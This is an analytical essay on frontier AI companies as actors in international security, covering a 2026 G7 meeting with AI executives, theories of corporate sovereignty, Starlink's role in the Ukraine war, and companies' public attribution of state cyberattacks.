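# Frontier AI Companies as Diplomatic Actors in International Security

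## What it means for a company to conduct foreign policy

Frontier AI companies build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best-known American-owned ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese. As part of their ordinary business, they now make choices that foreign and defence ministries used to regard as theirs, such as which countries may use a powerful technology and what an army may do with it. Some scholars see these companies as a new kind of sovereign, and others see them as firms that still answer to whichever government has jurisdiction over them.

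A lunch on 17 June 2026 offered evidence for both readings. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, spent the last day of their summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, with a group of AI executives. Donald Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Emmanuel Macron, the host, sat between Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. Altman held bilateral meetings with many of the heads of state. Amodei, Altman and Alexandr Wang of Meta each posed with Macron in the chair where a visiting president normally sits. Axios' *New global order* (2026) described the companies as the equivalent of nation-states. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) found only one earlier formal session between G7 leaders and private executives, with the heads of internet companies at Deauville in 2011.

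Five days before the lunch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its customers by nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told reporters on his way to the summit that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). At the lunch, Amodei sat beside a president, and Anthropic could not then legally offer the two models to that president's citizens. Altman advised the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

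### What counts

A company conducts foreign policy when it makes decisions that aim to affect relations between states, or that predictably affect them regardless of its aims. *Big Tech's Foreign Policy Takeover* (LaForge, 2025) describes an example of each. Google withdrew from China in 2010 over censorship demands and attempts to get into the accounts of human rights activists, and its co-founder Sergey Brin said "our focus has really been what's best for the Chinese people". After Washington restricted exports of advanced AI chips, Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market. Nvidia presumably wanted the sales, but its designs foreseeably changed how much the American restriction affected China.

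The definition excludes three related activities. The first is lobbying, because the government being lobbied still decides its own policy. The second is an ordinary sale abroad, which may matter a great deal to the buyer and seller without changing relations between their countries. The third is carrying out a government's foreign policy, as when a bank freezes an account because its government has sanctioned the owner. Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 falls into this third category, even though it affected Americans whom the order did not mention, because the company had no narrower way to comply.

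A company's own foreign policy is hard to separate from its compliance with government policy when it does more than the law requires. If a sanctions list covers ten firms in a country and a supplier stops selling to the entire country, the government is responsible for cutting off those ten firms, and the supplier is responsible for cutting off the rest.

### Rules in the model, the contract and the sign-up page

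Most of what a frontier AI company does in international affairs, it does by writing rules for its own product.

An alignment choice is a decision about what a model will do, refuse or say, which the developer carries out through training or filters. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public as a variant of Mythos 5 with restricted abilities for attacking computer systems, according to *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The limit applies in every country where the model is sold, and users see it only when the model refuses a request.

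A usage policy sets contractual limits on what customers may do. When Anthropic put its Claude model on classified US government networks in July 2025, the agreement restricted its use for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A model may still be able to do what the contract forbids, so enforcement depends on the company discovering a violation and being willing to suspend or sue the customer, which is harder when the customer is an army.

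Access terms determine who may use the service, by country, nationality, ownership or sector. A gated release, which limits access to selected partners, is among the strictest terms. Anthropic used one in April 2026 for Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws.

The three also differ in how quickly anyone can undo them. A company can rewrite its access terms overnight, but changing a contract clause usually has to wait for a renegotiation, and removing a disposition trained into a model may take another round of training. Much of this does not apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's consent. Several leading Chinese developers release models this way. Developers of open-weight models can still make alignment choices, but others can train them out, and the developers cannot deny a particular country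 access.

### Who is sovereign?

Rules of this kind are central to the claim that technology companies govern. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist and founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in "The Technopolar Moment", an October 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that big technology firms "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* applies this passage to AI companies. On Bremmer's account, governments make the laws of the physical world, but firms have final authority in the digital one because they write the algorithms that determine what happens there and the "terms and conditions" that determine who may enter, as GZERO Media's *State of the World with Ian Bremmer* summarised it. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer even suggested that the internet could end the system of territorial states usually dated to the Peace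 of Westphalia in 1648.

He revised this in 2025, writing in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that governments had reasserted their power. Washington had banned exports of advanced chips, and China had reined in its technology sector. Companies that depended on open borders, like Apple, had suffered, while those close to the US government, like Microsoft and Palantir, had prospered. Some Silicon Valley leaders who once hoped to escape the state were now trying to capture it. He described a hybrid system in which the United States is increasingly "technopolar" while China's firms serve the Communist Party. He also claimed that no government could move fast enough to rein in the few companies able to build advanced AI. The June 2026 order is hard to reconcile with that claim, because it was issued late on a Friday and two of the world's most capable models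 were unavailable by the next morning.

*Weaponised interdependence* (2019) presents the best-known theory on the other side, and it predates the AI boom. Farrell and Newman observe that global networks for money and information tend to develop a few hubs that carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over these hubs, and domestic institutions able to use that authority, can watch what flows through them (the panopticon effect) and cut others off (the chokepoint effect). In their theory, the company that owns a hub is mostly an instrument of the state.

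"Weaponized Interdependence," by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, shows how much a state's power over a network depends on institutions. In financial messaging, the system banks use to instruct one another, the United States and its allies could both monitor other states and cut them off, so long as they agreed with one another. In internet communications, the United States could monitor other states on its own but could not cut them off, because no domestic institution let it demand that. Frontier AI reaches its users over the same internet, but export control gave Washington a way to restrict access to AI models. Washington can also use procurement, as it did against Anthropic in a dispute over military use. Courts can restrain both the company and the government.

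The theory does not explain the long period before a government steps in. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, grants that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and firms, but points out that a few private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Governments are often badly placed to second-guess them. Segal notes that the labs understand their technology better than regulators do, and that US private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, against about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to be meaningful anyway.

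Much of the disagreement disappears once the state in question is specified. The United States could switch off Anthropic's models, and France could not have restored them. Segal expects companies to treat states just as unequally, and warns that they could cut weaker ones off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or content rules. Bremmer's thesis is more convincing when applied to Ireland or Kenya than to the United States or China.

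A third group of writers thinks the contest itself is badly described. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, sort relations between states and AI firms into four modes: state action can strengthen or constrain companies, and company action can strengthen or undermine states. States strengthen firms through subsidies and lenient antitrust enforcement, for example, and firms strengthen states by supplying surveillance tools and military systems. Several modes can operate at once. The US government reportedly lifted its June order within weeks, after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to give officials access to future models before release, and Anthropic got its customers back. This theory is weaker than the other two because it classifies events without predicting them, and Singh and Reuel concede that they cannot easily tell whether a company undermines a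 state on purpose. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, partly explains why states act as they do: governments that want national power have reason to rely on strong companies and to leave them unconstrained.

Several of these writers compare AI companies to the chartered trading companies of the colonial era. LaForge calls the analogy imperfect, partly because the British East India Company had a private army and collected taxes, whereas AI companies have neither soldiers nor territory. The more useful part of the analogy may be that the British Parliament took away the company's government of India after the rebellion of 1857.

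### Legal standing

The companies' legal standing is much lower than their seats at Évian suggest. A company cannot make a treaty. In 1952 the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's attempt to treat the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's concession from Iran as a treaty, holding that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation. An agreement between a frontier AI company and a foreign ministry is not a treaty either. It may be a binding contract or a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that no law compels. Company envoys have no diplomatic immunity.

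A company's home state, whose law it is chiefly subject to, regulates it most directly. Altman told the G7 leaders that OpenAI would be "governed by the laws of the United States", and added that he recognised the sovereignty of the other democracies in the room. Other states can regulate what a company does on their territory, as the European Union does through its AI Act. Within those limits, a firm has considerable freedom. In the United States, it can generally choose its terms of sale, even when selling to its own government. CFR's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* centres on the tension between this freedom and the state's sole command of the legitimate use of force.

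International rules give companies more expectations than obligations. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, call on companies to respect human rights wherever they operate, look for harms they may be causing and help put them right. No court enforces the principles themselves, although France and a few other countries have written parts of them into national law. AI-specific rules are also mostly non-binding, and few countries have helped make them. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and that at least a hundred states were party to none.

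### The people who do the talking

Companies have nevertheless built something like a diplomatic service. On 4 August 2026 Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei. He is a former justice of the California Supreme Court and former head of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. His job includes managing relations with the company's own government, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer is Chris Lehane, a political strategist who once worked in Bill Clinton's White House. Lehane spoke for the company about Altman's trip to Évian, according to Çelebi (2026), in *AI leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and Anthropic to join G7 summit*.

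States have also sent diplomats to the technology industry. In 2017 Denmark appointed Casper Klynge as the first ambassador to the industry, based in Silicon Valley. The European Union opened an office in San Francisco in 2022, and LaForge counts dozens of countries with diplomatic missions in the area. Klynge left in 2020 to run Microsoft's government affairs in Europe, which suggests that the two jobs had become similar.

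### Four questions

Diplomatic titles and seating plans are weak evidence of a company's power. Whether a company conducted foreign policy in a given case, and how much its decision mattered, depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What did the company control? A satellite network, a cloud account and a model's refusals give different kinds of leverage, and the leverage shrinks if the customer can buy the same thing elsewhere.
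2. Who made the decision? It may have been a chief executive acting alone, a board, a safety team applying a written policy, or officials whose instructions the company was following. For Chinese companies the last possibility is often the hardest to check from outside.
3. Which states gained or lost? The answer may include states that were not party to the dispute, as Canada and France were not in June 2026.
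4. Could a government overrule the company? This depends on law and also on time. A court order that arrives after a battle has overruled very little, and a power that the home state holds may be of no use to the state that is suffering the consequences.

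## Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX was deciding where the Ukrainian army could get online long before any AI company argued with a defence ministry about the use of its model. SpaceX, an American rocket and satellite company run by Elon Musk, operates the Starlink satellite internet service. Ukraine's land, naval and air forces all use Starlink, and George Barros, an American military analyst, called it "the backbone of military communications in Ukraine" in October 2026. Russian units in Ukraine also depended on it until SpaceX shut them out in February 2026.

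### How the lever works

Starlink has about 11,000 satellites in low orbit. Users connect through terminals, flat dishes small enough to carry in a backpack or bolt to a drone. A terminal exchanges signals with a satellite passing overhead, which relays them to a ground station with an ordinary internet connection. SpaceX's software needs each terminal's location and owner to provide this service, and the company can use the same information to restrict it. SpaceX can turn coverage on or off by area (geofencing), admit or block individual terminals, and disconnect any terminal moving faster than a set speed. The speed limit can ruin a drone attack without affecting a command post.

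Starlink is difficult to jam because its beams are narrow and a jammer usually has to get close to the terminal. As a result, for much of the war Russian electronic warfare units struggled to disrupt service at the front, something a few engineers in California could do by changing a setting.

### Terminals and money

About an hour before the Russian invasion of 24 February 2022, a cyberattack knocked out the Ukrainian service of Viasat, another American satellite company. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink. SpaceX switched it on, and the first shipment of terminals arrived on 28 February. SpaceX had spent about six weeks seeking permission to operate in Ukraine, and its president, Gwynne Shotwell, later said the company took the tweet as approval.

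By 6 April SpaceX had sent about 5,000 terminals. It donated 3,667 of them, and the US aid agency USAID bought the rest. By mid-August Ukraine had more than 20,000. Governments and other outside donors had paid some or all of the price of about 85% of these, with Poland the largest buyer at almost 9,000. The monthly connections cost more than the terminals, and these donors covered only about 30% of that cost. SpaceX said it was paying the other 70%. It calculated that share by valuing every connection at its top rate of $4,500 a month, although most terminals had been signed up for a $500 plan.

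In July 2022 Ukraine's top general, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, asked Musk for 6,200 more terminals, and SpaceX told him to ask the Pentagon. In September the company wrote to the Pentagon that it could not fund the existing terminals indefinitely and asked it to take over the funding, which would cost $124 million for the rest of 2022 and nearly $380 million for a full year. The letter leaked in October, while Musk was promoting his own peace plan, which had prompted a Ukrainian ambassador to swear at him in public. On 14 October Musk repeated that SpaceX could not go on paying, but he reversed himself the next day. According to Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, Shotwell was furious because the Pentagon had a $145 million cheque ready for her.

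In June 2023, the Pentagon signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. It has kept the terms secret, but the deal reportedly covered 400 to 500 terminals and let the Pentagon control where they worked. Those terminals were at most 2.5% of the number already in the country.

### Crimea

The best-known story about Starlink was wrong as first published. In September 2023 the *Washington Post* printed an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk about a Ukrainian attack, a year earlier, on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. Ukraine had sent sea drones carrying explosives and steered by Starlink. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* quotes Isaacson's claim that Musk had "secretly" ordered SpaceX engineers to cut the service in a 100-kilometre zone off Crimea. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Fedorov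 pleaded with Musk by text, describing the secret weapon and calling him "the person who is changing the world through technology".

Musk replied on X that the regions in question "were not activated" and that SpaceX had not deactivated anything. He had turned down an emergency request to switch coverage on. He said the obvious purpose was to sink most of the Russian fleet at anchor, and that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). US sanctions also restricted services to occupied Crimea at the time. Isaacson accepted the correction, writing that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage extended to Crimea.

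The newspaper's correction, which The Daily Wire quoted, said that Musk had "already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack began, whereas Musk said that nobody had ever turned it on. Either way, the decision was his. Snopes (2023) interpreted his reply as effectively admitting that he had prevented the attack, and Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, blamed him for the deaths of civilians and children.

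### Kherson

The second case became public on 25 July 2025, when Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's counteroffensive in late September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were trying to surround Russian forces near Beryslav in the Kherson region. The report's central claim rests on three unnamed people who knew of the order, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. They said that Musk gave the order to Michael Nicolls, a senior engineer in California, who told colleagues "We have to do this" (quoted in Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia*). According to RBC-Ukraine's summary, employees then deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and the outage also reached parts of the Donetsk region. Ukrainian troops lost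 contact with one another and drone crews lost their video. Reuters attributed the order to fear that a Russian defeat would lead Moscow to use nuclear weapons.

SpaceX called Reuters' reporting inaccurate without identifying an error, and pointed to an earlier statement of its commitment to serving Ukraine. Three anonymous insiders and Ukrainian accounts of an outage support the reporting, while SpaceX offered a general denial. This is decent evidence that coverage failed and that Musk ordered the shutdown, but weaker evidence about his reasons. The encirclement stalled, but Ukraine recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson in November, so the shutdown may have caused deaths and delayed Ukraine's advance without changing who ultimately held the territory.

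### Switching off and declining to switch on

Isaacson told Fox News that "the same point" held despite his error about timing, because Musk had decided not to let Ukraine use Starlink for the attack (Fox News' *'Elon Musk' author clarifies claim on Ukraine strike*). The Russian fleet survived the night in both the original and corrected accounts, but the difference between them matters for the customer.

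If Reuters is right, the withdrawal of coverage at Kherson was more serious than the refusal to extend it to Crimea, and is better evidence for Bremmer's claim that technology firms exercise a kind of sovereignty. Commanders plan around the coverage they have. A commander who is refused more can look for another way to steer the drones or call off the mission, but if the company removes coverage during an operation, the troops are already in the field. Withdrawal also makes one side worse off than it was the day before, while a company that refuses to extend its service is in roughly the same position as one that never entered the war.

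The crews of the sea drones, however, experienced a refusal of coverage as a shutdown, because nobody had told them where coverage ended. If a supplier keeps its coverage map secret, a limit it set months ago can still surprise a user in the middle of a mission. SpaceX had reasons for secrecy, since a published map would also have helped Russia, but it could have told Ukraine's general staff where the limits were.

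### Why Washington bought a contract

By the autumn of 2022, some senior Pentagon officials worried that Musk might turn Starlink off. In October a reporter asked whether the Pentagon was considering using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. A spokeswoman said she was not aware of any such plan.

American law makes it much easier to stop a company from serving foreigners than to make it serve them. Sanctions and export controls can end a service overnight, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. The Defense Production Act lets the government make a firm accept an order and prioritize it, but the firm still gets paid, so even forcing SpaceX to provide the service would have produced something like a contract. It would also have risked a lawsuit from a company that the Pentagon needed to launch its satellites.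 SpaceX was asking for money, so buying the service was easier, and it also let the Pentagon negotiate over the settings.

In February 2023 Shotwell announced that SpaceX had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling combat drones through Starlink. She said the company had meant the service for hospitals, banks and families and had never agreed to its use as a weapon. Podolyak answered that companies had to choose between Ukraine's freedom and Russia's "right" to kill and seize territory. SpaceX's eventual solution was Starshield, a version of the service for governments that runs on the Starlink satellites with stronger encryption. Musk described Starlink as a civilian service that stayed out of combat, and Starshield as owned and controlled by the US government.

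This arrangement gave Ukraine some protection from Musk's judgement. It did so by making Ukraine more dependent on the White House.

### 2025: the paying customer

In February 2025, US negotiators pressing Ukraine for access to its minerals raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink, three people told Reuters. Musk denied it. On 9 March he wrote on X that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off". Radosław Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, replied that Poland paid about $50 million a year for the Ukrainian service and would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, accused Sikorski of making things up and told him to say thank you. Musk called Sikorski a "small man" and said there was no substitute for Starlink. He also promised never to turn the terminals off or use them as a bargaining chip.

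Poland had been the largest foreign buyer of terminals, and by 2024 it was paying the subscriptions on more than 20,000 of them. This gave it no say over coverage. Its foreign minister could threaten to switch providers, but as Musk pointed out, there was no comparable service.

### February 2026: blocking the Russian terminals

Russian forces had been buying terminals through other countries for years. SpaceX blocked service inside Russia, but a terminal smuggled to the front started working as it neared Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). Geofencing could not separate the two sides' terminals because the armies occupy the same area along a moving front. Russian developers also began fitting terminals to attack drones in large numbers, which extended the drones' range and let them threaten supply roads well behind Ukrainian lines. The Institute for the Study of War, an American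 think tank, assessed that Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian logistics in January 2026.

By 31 January, days after a drone strike on a passenger train, Ukraine and SpaceX had responded by cutting off any terminal moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour. On 2 February Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced a whitelist, under which SpaceX would disconnect every unregistered terminal in Ukraine. According to The Insider, soldiers registered their terminals through DELTA, the army's battlefield management system, and civilians registered theirs through public service centres or the state services portal.

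The effect was quick, though most of the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said that Russian assaults had declined on parts of the front (bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026)). Russian military bloggers also complained loudly, which is better evidence because they had no reason to favour Ukraine. Between 11 and 15 February, Ukrainian forces retook 201 square kilometres, and Euromaidan Press credited the outage with creating the opportunity. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but official Ukrainian sources did not comment on the gains, and nobody can say how much ground Ukraine would have retaken without the outage. Kolomychenko (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thought that Russia could find a replacement for Starlink.

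SpaceX's decision, made at Ukraine's request, hurt Russia. Few people outside Russia objected, partly because Ukraine has the right to decide who may operate radio equipment on its territory and had authorised none of the Russian terminals.

### October 2026: who gave the order?

On the morning of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones began losing their Starshield connection when they flew faster than 160 kilometres an hour. The threshold fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and rose again a day later, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The cap hampered strikes on Russian supply lines and, more dangerously, the interceptors that Ukraine uses against Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Washington was then pressing Kyiv to stop bombing Russian refineries, strikes that President Trump blamed for high fuel prices before the November midterm elections.

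Nobody has accepted responsibility, and the reporting conflicts.

- Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House and that Pentagon leaders received a message to slow the service (The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026)). A senior US official denied only that the president had made such a request.
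- Other sources told CBS News that the decision was Musk's (CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*). The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources agreed that he gave the order, and disagreed on whether he and Trump had spoken beforehand (Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (2026)).
- Musk at first said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limit was up to the military or the president. He later said that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms of service, which Ukrainian officials firmly denied (Сизов (2026), in *Україна повідомляє про нові збої в роботі Starshield*).

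The accounts are compatible if someone in the White House asked and Musk complied, but that is a guess. Trump telephoned Musk and asked him to lift the cap, the *Journal* reported (Meduza's *Trump called Elon Musk to ask him to lift restrictions* (2026)). If the government controlled Starshield as Musk described, Trump should have called the Pentagon instead. On 22 October Trump said publicly that Musk had "put it back", and Zelensky confirmed on 24 October that speeds were back to normal. The Swiss newspaper *NZZ* reported that Ukraine had to promise to stop attacking Russian oil facilities in return.

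On 12 November, with American envoys in Moscow for talks with Vladimir Putin, Zelensky reported that the cap had returned, at 161 kilometres an hour along the whole front. A SpaceX official told Howard Altman that this was "false" and that nothing had changed (*Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, 2026). Two days later, an American journalist reported that SpaceX had attributed the limits to a "technical issue" (NV, *SpaceX blames Starshield speed limits in Ukraine on 'technical issue'*), which is hard to reconcile with the official's denial. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, said that Ukrainian strike drones were having to fly slower and that Russia was shooting down more of them.

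The Pentagon's watchdog declined a request from senators of both parties to investigate the October restrictions. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee has told Musk to preserve his records, and Democrats plan to begin an inquiry in January 2027, according to h.ua's *Демократи в Сенаті США готують розслідування обмежень Starshield в Україні* (2026). The inquiry may establish who ordered the restrictions, but it will come too late to help anyone whom interceptors failed to protect in October.

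### Is the United States responsible?

Under international law, a state is not normally responsible for a private company's conduct unless the state directed or controlled that conduct or later adopted it as its own. But Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of companies, and requires that private activities have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". For Starlink, that state is the United States, which licenses the satellites and launches.

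Lawyers disagree about how far a government's responsibility for its companies' space activities extends. On a narrow reading, a government only has to make sure that its companies obey the treaty itself, for example by not putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and where a firm offers internet service is a commercial matter. On a broad reading, whatever a company does in space counts as the act of its state. Since Article III requires space activities to comply with international law generally, the United States would then be responsible for Starlink's part in an attack as though the US Space Force ran the service. It is also debatable whether geofencing is a space activity at all, since it takes effect on the ground.

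Even the broad reading would not help Ukraine much. No rule obliges the United States to provide Ukraine with internet access, so Musk's refusal over Crimea would not be a breach even if it counted as an American act. A shutdown might breach a contract, but that would be a matter for the parties to the contract. The treaty is more useful to Russia. In October 2022 a Russian diplomat, Konstantin Vorontsov, told a UN committee that using civilian satellites in the war was questionable under the treaty, and that such "quasi-civilian" systems could become legitimate targets for retaliation. The United States would answer that Ukraine is defending itself and that other states may lawfully help it.

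The duty of supervision matters more in practice. In 2022 the United States had no specific legal procedure for authorising or restraining Starlink's military use, so the Crimea decision fell to Musk more or less by default. By 2026 Ukraine was taking such questions to the US government. Zelensky said that his defence ministry had asked for American approval, and for more than $1 billion, to use Starlink over Russian territory (UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*).

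### Satellites and AI models as levers

SpaceX has owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, since February 2026. Musk now runs both the satellite network that Ukraine's army depends on and a large American AI company, which give him similar kinds of control. A company that hosts its own model can cut off an account as quickly as SpaceX can block a terminal, from another continent and without the customer's consent. Both can also weaken a service instead of ending it, and restricting a model from certain military tasks is roughly equivalent to capping a drone's speed.

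The biggest difference between Starlink and frontier AI is that AI is easier to replace. Starlink's rivals are far smaller. Eutelsat's OneWeb, the main European one, has around 650 satellites, and Howard Altman noted that even Ukrainian officials concede that the network their country is building will not come close to replacing SpaceX's. An army that loses one AI model can buy another, often of similar quality, although several of the best suppliers are American and one order from Washington could stop all of those. It can also keep an open-weight model in reserve on its own computers, a kind of backup that does not exist for satellite networks. Nobody can switch these models off, though the best are some months behind the leading American ones.

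Cutting off a communications link can also do harm faster than cutting off a language model. An interceptor that loses its link in flight misses its target within seconds, whereas most military work with language models, such as summarising intelligence or planning logistics, would slow down and then recover as staff changed tools. Recovery could take longer as armies build models into weapons and command systems, because replacing a model there means testing the whole system again. A model stored on board a drone, however, would keep working even if its developer cut off service.

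AI companies know less than SpaceX does about where their customers are. SpaceX has to locate a terminal to serve it, whereas an AI company sees an account and an internet address, and a user can disguise both through a reseller or a private network. Blocking a model in one country is therefore either easier to evade than blocking Starlink in one area, or far too broad, as Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 was. A more precise system might resemble the one used against Russian terminals, which SpaceX could identify only after Ukraine supplied a list of everyone entitled to connect.

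A company could also hide a restriction more easily in an AI model than in a satellite service. Zelensky could allege a specific speed cap of 161 kilometres an hour, although SpaceX denied it and Howard Altman could not independently verify it. A ministry that suspected an AI supplier of quietly making its model worse at a military task would have no similarly simple measurement, and would have to distinguish the change from ordinary variation in the model's answers.

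## Companies that name the states behind cyberattacks

Cybersecurity and AI companies have power because they know who is attacking whom, whereas SpaceX had power in Ukraine because it could cut off internet service. When a company publicly attributes a cyberattack to a named state or group, it makes an accusation that governments used to make themselves and often preferred to avoid. The accused state usually has to respond in public, and the company's home state has to decide whether to back the claim.

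### From log files to a country

The evidence a company can use to attribute a cyberattack depends on what it can see. A security firm hired after a break-in can examine the victim's machines, including any malicious software on them and the addresses of the servers that received the stolen files. An AI developer can see what the attacker typed, what the model did in response and at what hours, and the account's payment details and internet address, but it cannot see work the attacker did without its model. Some users identify themselves. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the staff of three Iranian propaganda operations used foreign phone numbers and disguised their location, but then told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were.

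Analysts then look for related incidents. If two break-ins share a server, an unusual piece of code or a set of habits, the same team probably carried out both, and the analysts give that team a label. Mandiant, an American security firm, used numbers such as APT1, for "advanced persistent threat". Anthropic uses GTG, for "generative threat group". By using a label, a company claims that one group carried out all of these incidents, but makes no claim about who employs the group. Each company groups incidents using its own data, so the same hackers often have several names. Microsoft, for example, calls one group of Russian hackers Midnight Blizzard, while its competitor CrowdStrike calls them Cozy Bear.

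Linking a hacking group to a country is harder than giving it a label. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explained in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* why the company blamed China for a 2025 espionage campaign. The group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. Its members worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. The overlap is the best evidence, but it depends on the earlier attributions being correct. The working hours are weak evidence because attackers can choose their hours and several other countries share China's time zone.

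Analysts usually rate their confidence as low, medium or high, a scale that intelligence agencies also use. High confidence means good evidence from several sources, but not proof. Parts of the same claim can have different levels. In one 2026 case, Anthropic had high confidence that a single actor controlled two sets of accounts that were monitoring Chinese dissidents, and medium confidence that this actor was a contractor with government clients. Whether the actor is a contractor or a ministry matters legally, because a state is always responsible for its own ministries but has only limited responsibility for contractors, as it does for other private companies. *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* argues that the most advanced states can now identify the machines behind an intrusion without much difficulty, but that establishing who is legally responsible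 remains hard.

Analysts used to treat a sophisticated operation as a sign of a state with money and trained staff. Anthropic now considers sophistication unreliable evidence of state involvement, because it has seen individuals use AI to run campaigns that would recently have needed a team.

Finally, the company decides what to publish. A full report includes indicators of compromise, such as server addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, which other organisations can search for on their own networks. Companies often hold back the names of victims, how they detected the attackers, and anything a partner or government gave them in confidence.

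### Google, Mandiant and Microsoft

Google's withdrawal from China began on 12 January 2010, when it announced that attackers in the country had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property. It did not directly accuse the Chinese government, but it said in the same statement that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, which left little doubt about whom it blamed. Google had already briefed Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, and she publicly asked Beijing for an explanation the same day.

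In February 2013 Mandiant accused Unit 61398 of the Chinese army of hacking 141 companies over seven years, as the American law professor Kristen Eichensehr recounts in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*. Mandiant had traced the group it called APT1 to the part of Shanghai where the unit had its headquarters, and it published more than 3,000 technical indicators of the group's activity. The only other explanation it offered was that a secret organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. China's defence ministry replied that internet addresses prove little because hackers routinely hijack them. In May 2014 US prosecutors indicted five of the unit's officers for stealing from American companies, including US Steel and Westinghouse. China suspended its participation in a joint working group with the US on cyber issues, and none of the officers has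 stood trial.

Microsoft named Russian attackers while it was helping to defend Ukraine. Hours before Russia invaded in February 2022, Microsoft analysts found a destructive program on Ukrainian networks and warned the government in Kyiv. A White House official then asked the company to share the code with Poland, the Baltic states and other European countries. That April, Microsoft reported that at least six Russia-aligned groups had launched more than 237 operations against Ukraine. In June, it reported that Russian hackers had also targeted 128 organisations in 42 other countries. Some security researchers thought the June report contained too little technical evidence, and others made the same complaint about Anthropic three years later.

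### The Digital Geneva Convention

In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for a Digital Geneva Convention. Governments would promise not to attack civilian infrastructure or private companies in peacetime. Technology companies would act as a neutral "digital Switzerland", protecting customers everywhere and helping no one attack them. An independent organisation would investigate attacks and publish evidence against the states responsible, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear programmes.

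Microsoft had outlined the attribution body a year earlier, with experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Others disagreed about who should belong. Eichensehr describes a 2014 proposal from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, for a council of states, and a 2017 proposal from the research organisation RAND for a body that excluded states. A council of states would have had authority, but its members would have been judging one another. RAND's version would have been more independent, but governments would have had less reason to share intelligence with it or accept its findings.

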